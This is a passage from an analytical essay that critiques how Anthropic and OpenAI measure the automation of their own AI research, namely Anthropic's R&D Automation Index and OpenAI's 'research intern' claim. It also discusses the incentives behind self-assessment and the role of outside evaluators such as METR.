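Anthropic has also tried to measure automation more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a prototype R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

- AL0: AI has no part in the work
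- AL3: AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction
- AL4: AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously, from identifying the problem to putting a solution into use

Anthropic's own models rated the company's work on this scale using internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

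The index handles the levels properly, because Anthropic reports the share of work at each level instead of averaging them. Its weakness is the boundary between levels. If 26% of the work is at AL4 and more than 90% is at AL3 or above, at least 64% is at AL3. A slightly more generous rater could move one in eight of those AL3 cases up a level, which would raise the headline figure to 34% with no change in what Claude did. The distinction between "large portions" and "most" of a task is vague enough to allow this.

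The 26% also depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose staff do 100 tasks a week, and cheap agents make it worthwhile to add 35 small tasks that nobody would have done before. If Claude leads those 35, it leads 26% of the 135 tasks, even though people do as much work as they did before. Weighting tasks by importance would fix this, but someone would have to judge how important each task is. Epoch AI has also published a detailed list of the tasks in AI research, which would help companies divide the work in the same way, but it cautions that such a list isn't enough on its own to monitor automation.

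Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring research automation and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Models tend to favour their own answers, as GDPval's designers noted, and a model rating Slack messages may have trouble identifying who had an idea. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that other labs could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it.

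To check Claude's ratings, an outsider would need the rules for dividing and weighting the work, and a random sample of the rated records. Several people, including some who don't work for Anthropic, could rate the sample without knowing which month each record came from, to measure how well they agreed with one another and with Claude. The outsider should also confirm that the same version of Claude rated February and August, since a newer model that applied the term "leading" more loosely could produce some of the rise. The rating method probably doesn't explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could easily explain a later rise from 26% to 32%.

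### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met that goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

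Much of the evidence is about how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The workday figure also includes time agents spend on bad ideas.

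OpenAI's evidence on success is closer to the definition. A model classified researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Those cases may well include much of the open-ended research that is hardest to judge.

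The intern can need help and still qualify, because the definition allows for human direction without limiting how much. Correcting one file name and rescuing the whole project both count as interventions. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that completes a three-day task once in five attempts might qualify. And although the definition mentions tasks of a few days, the intervention figure OpenAI highlights is for tasks of a day or less.

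A comparison with human interns would make the claim easier to assess. OpenAI could give interns the same assignments as the agents, count how often supervisors stepped in, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who had done the work. The interns might need more help than the agents. METR's study of code maintainers showed that such a comparison can greatly change how results are interpreted.

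Some of OpenAI's less formal evidence is more persuasive than its totals. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Researchers were probably getting help from the agents instead, which no benchmark would have revealed. The same data also show that agents contribute little to high-level planning, which remained a tiny fraction of their output.

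OpenAI acknowledges that although its researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, they also had much more computing power than in 2025. It adds that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because as AI takes over some tasks, the ones it can't do will take up more of researchers' time and slow everything else down.

### Who marks the work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes the company for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade. The same is largely true of Anthropic's surveys and index.

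Self-interest can lead a company to overstate or understate its progress. A claim to have automated research impresses investors and recruits, and OpenAI had announced a deadline that it would have been embarrassing to miss. But crossing a safety threshold brings costs and scrutiny, which gives a company a reason to say it hasn't crossed one. We should therefore be most suspicious when a company announces that it has reached a goal, as OpenAI did with its intern, or that it hasn't reached a threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5.

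METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some evidence that readers of the public report would have underestimated how fast the company was moving, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

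Assessments should involve the developer, because the best evidence is inside the company. METR could estimate the acceleration only because Anthropic gave it results for unreleased models, data on computing and interviews with staff. With this evidence, METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which nobody could have done from public benchmark scores. It could also discount weak evidence, such as the twelvefold figure, which came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with little effort.

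But readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. This reason is serious, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors and a stock-market flotation planned for the same month.

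METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models and free use of them. It has reported disagreement among its staff about what the evidence meant. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy. The analysis will be useful, but it will be another self-assessment.

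According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If two of those organisations studied the same confidential evidence and wrote down their verdicts before discussing them, the public would learn how far they agreed, even if Anthropic never released the evidence.
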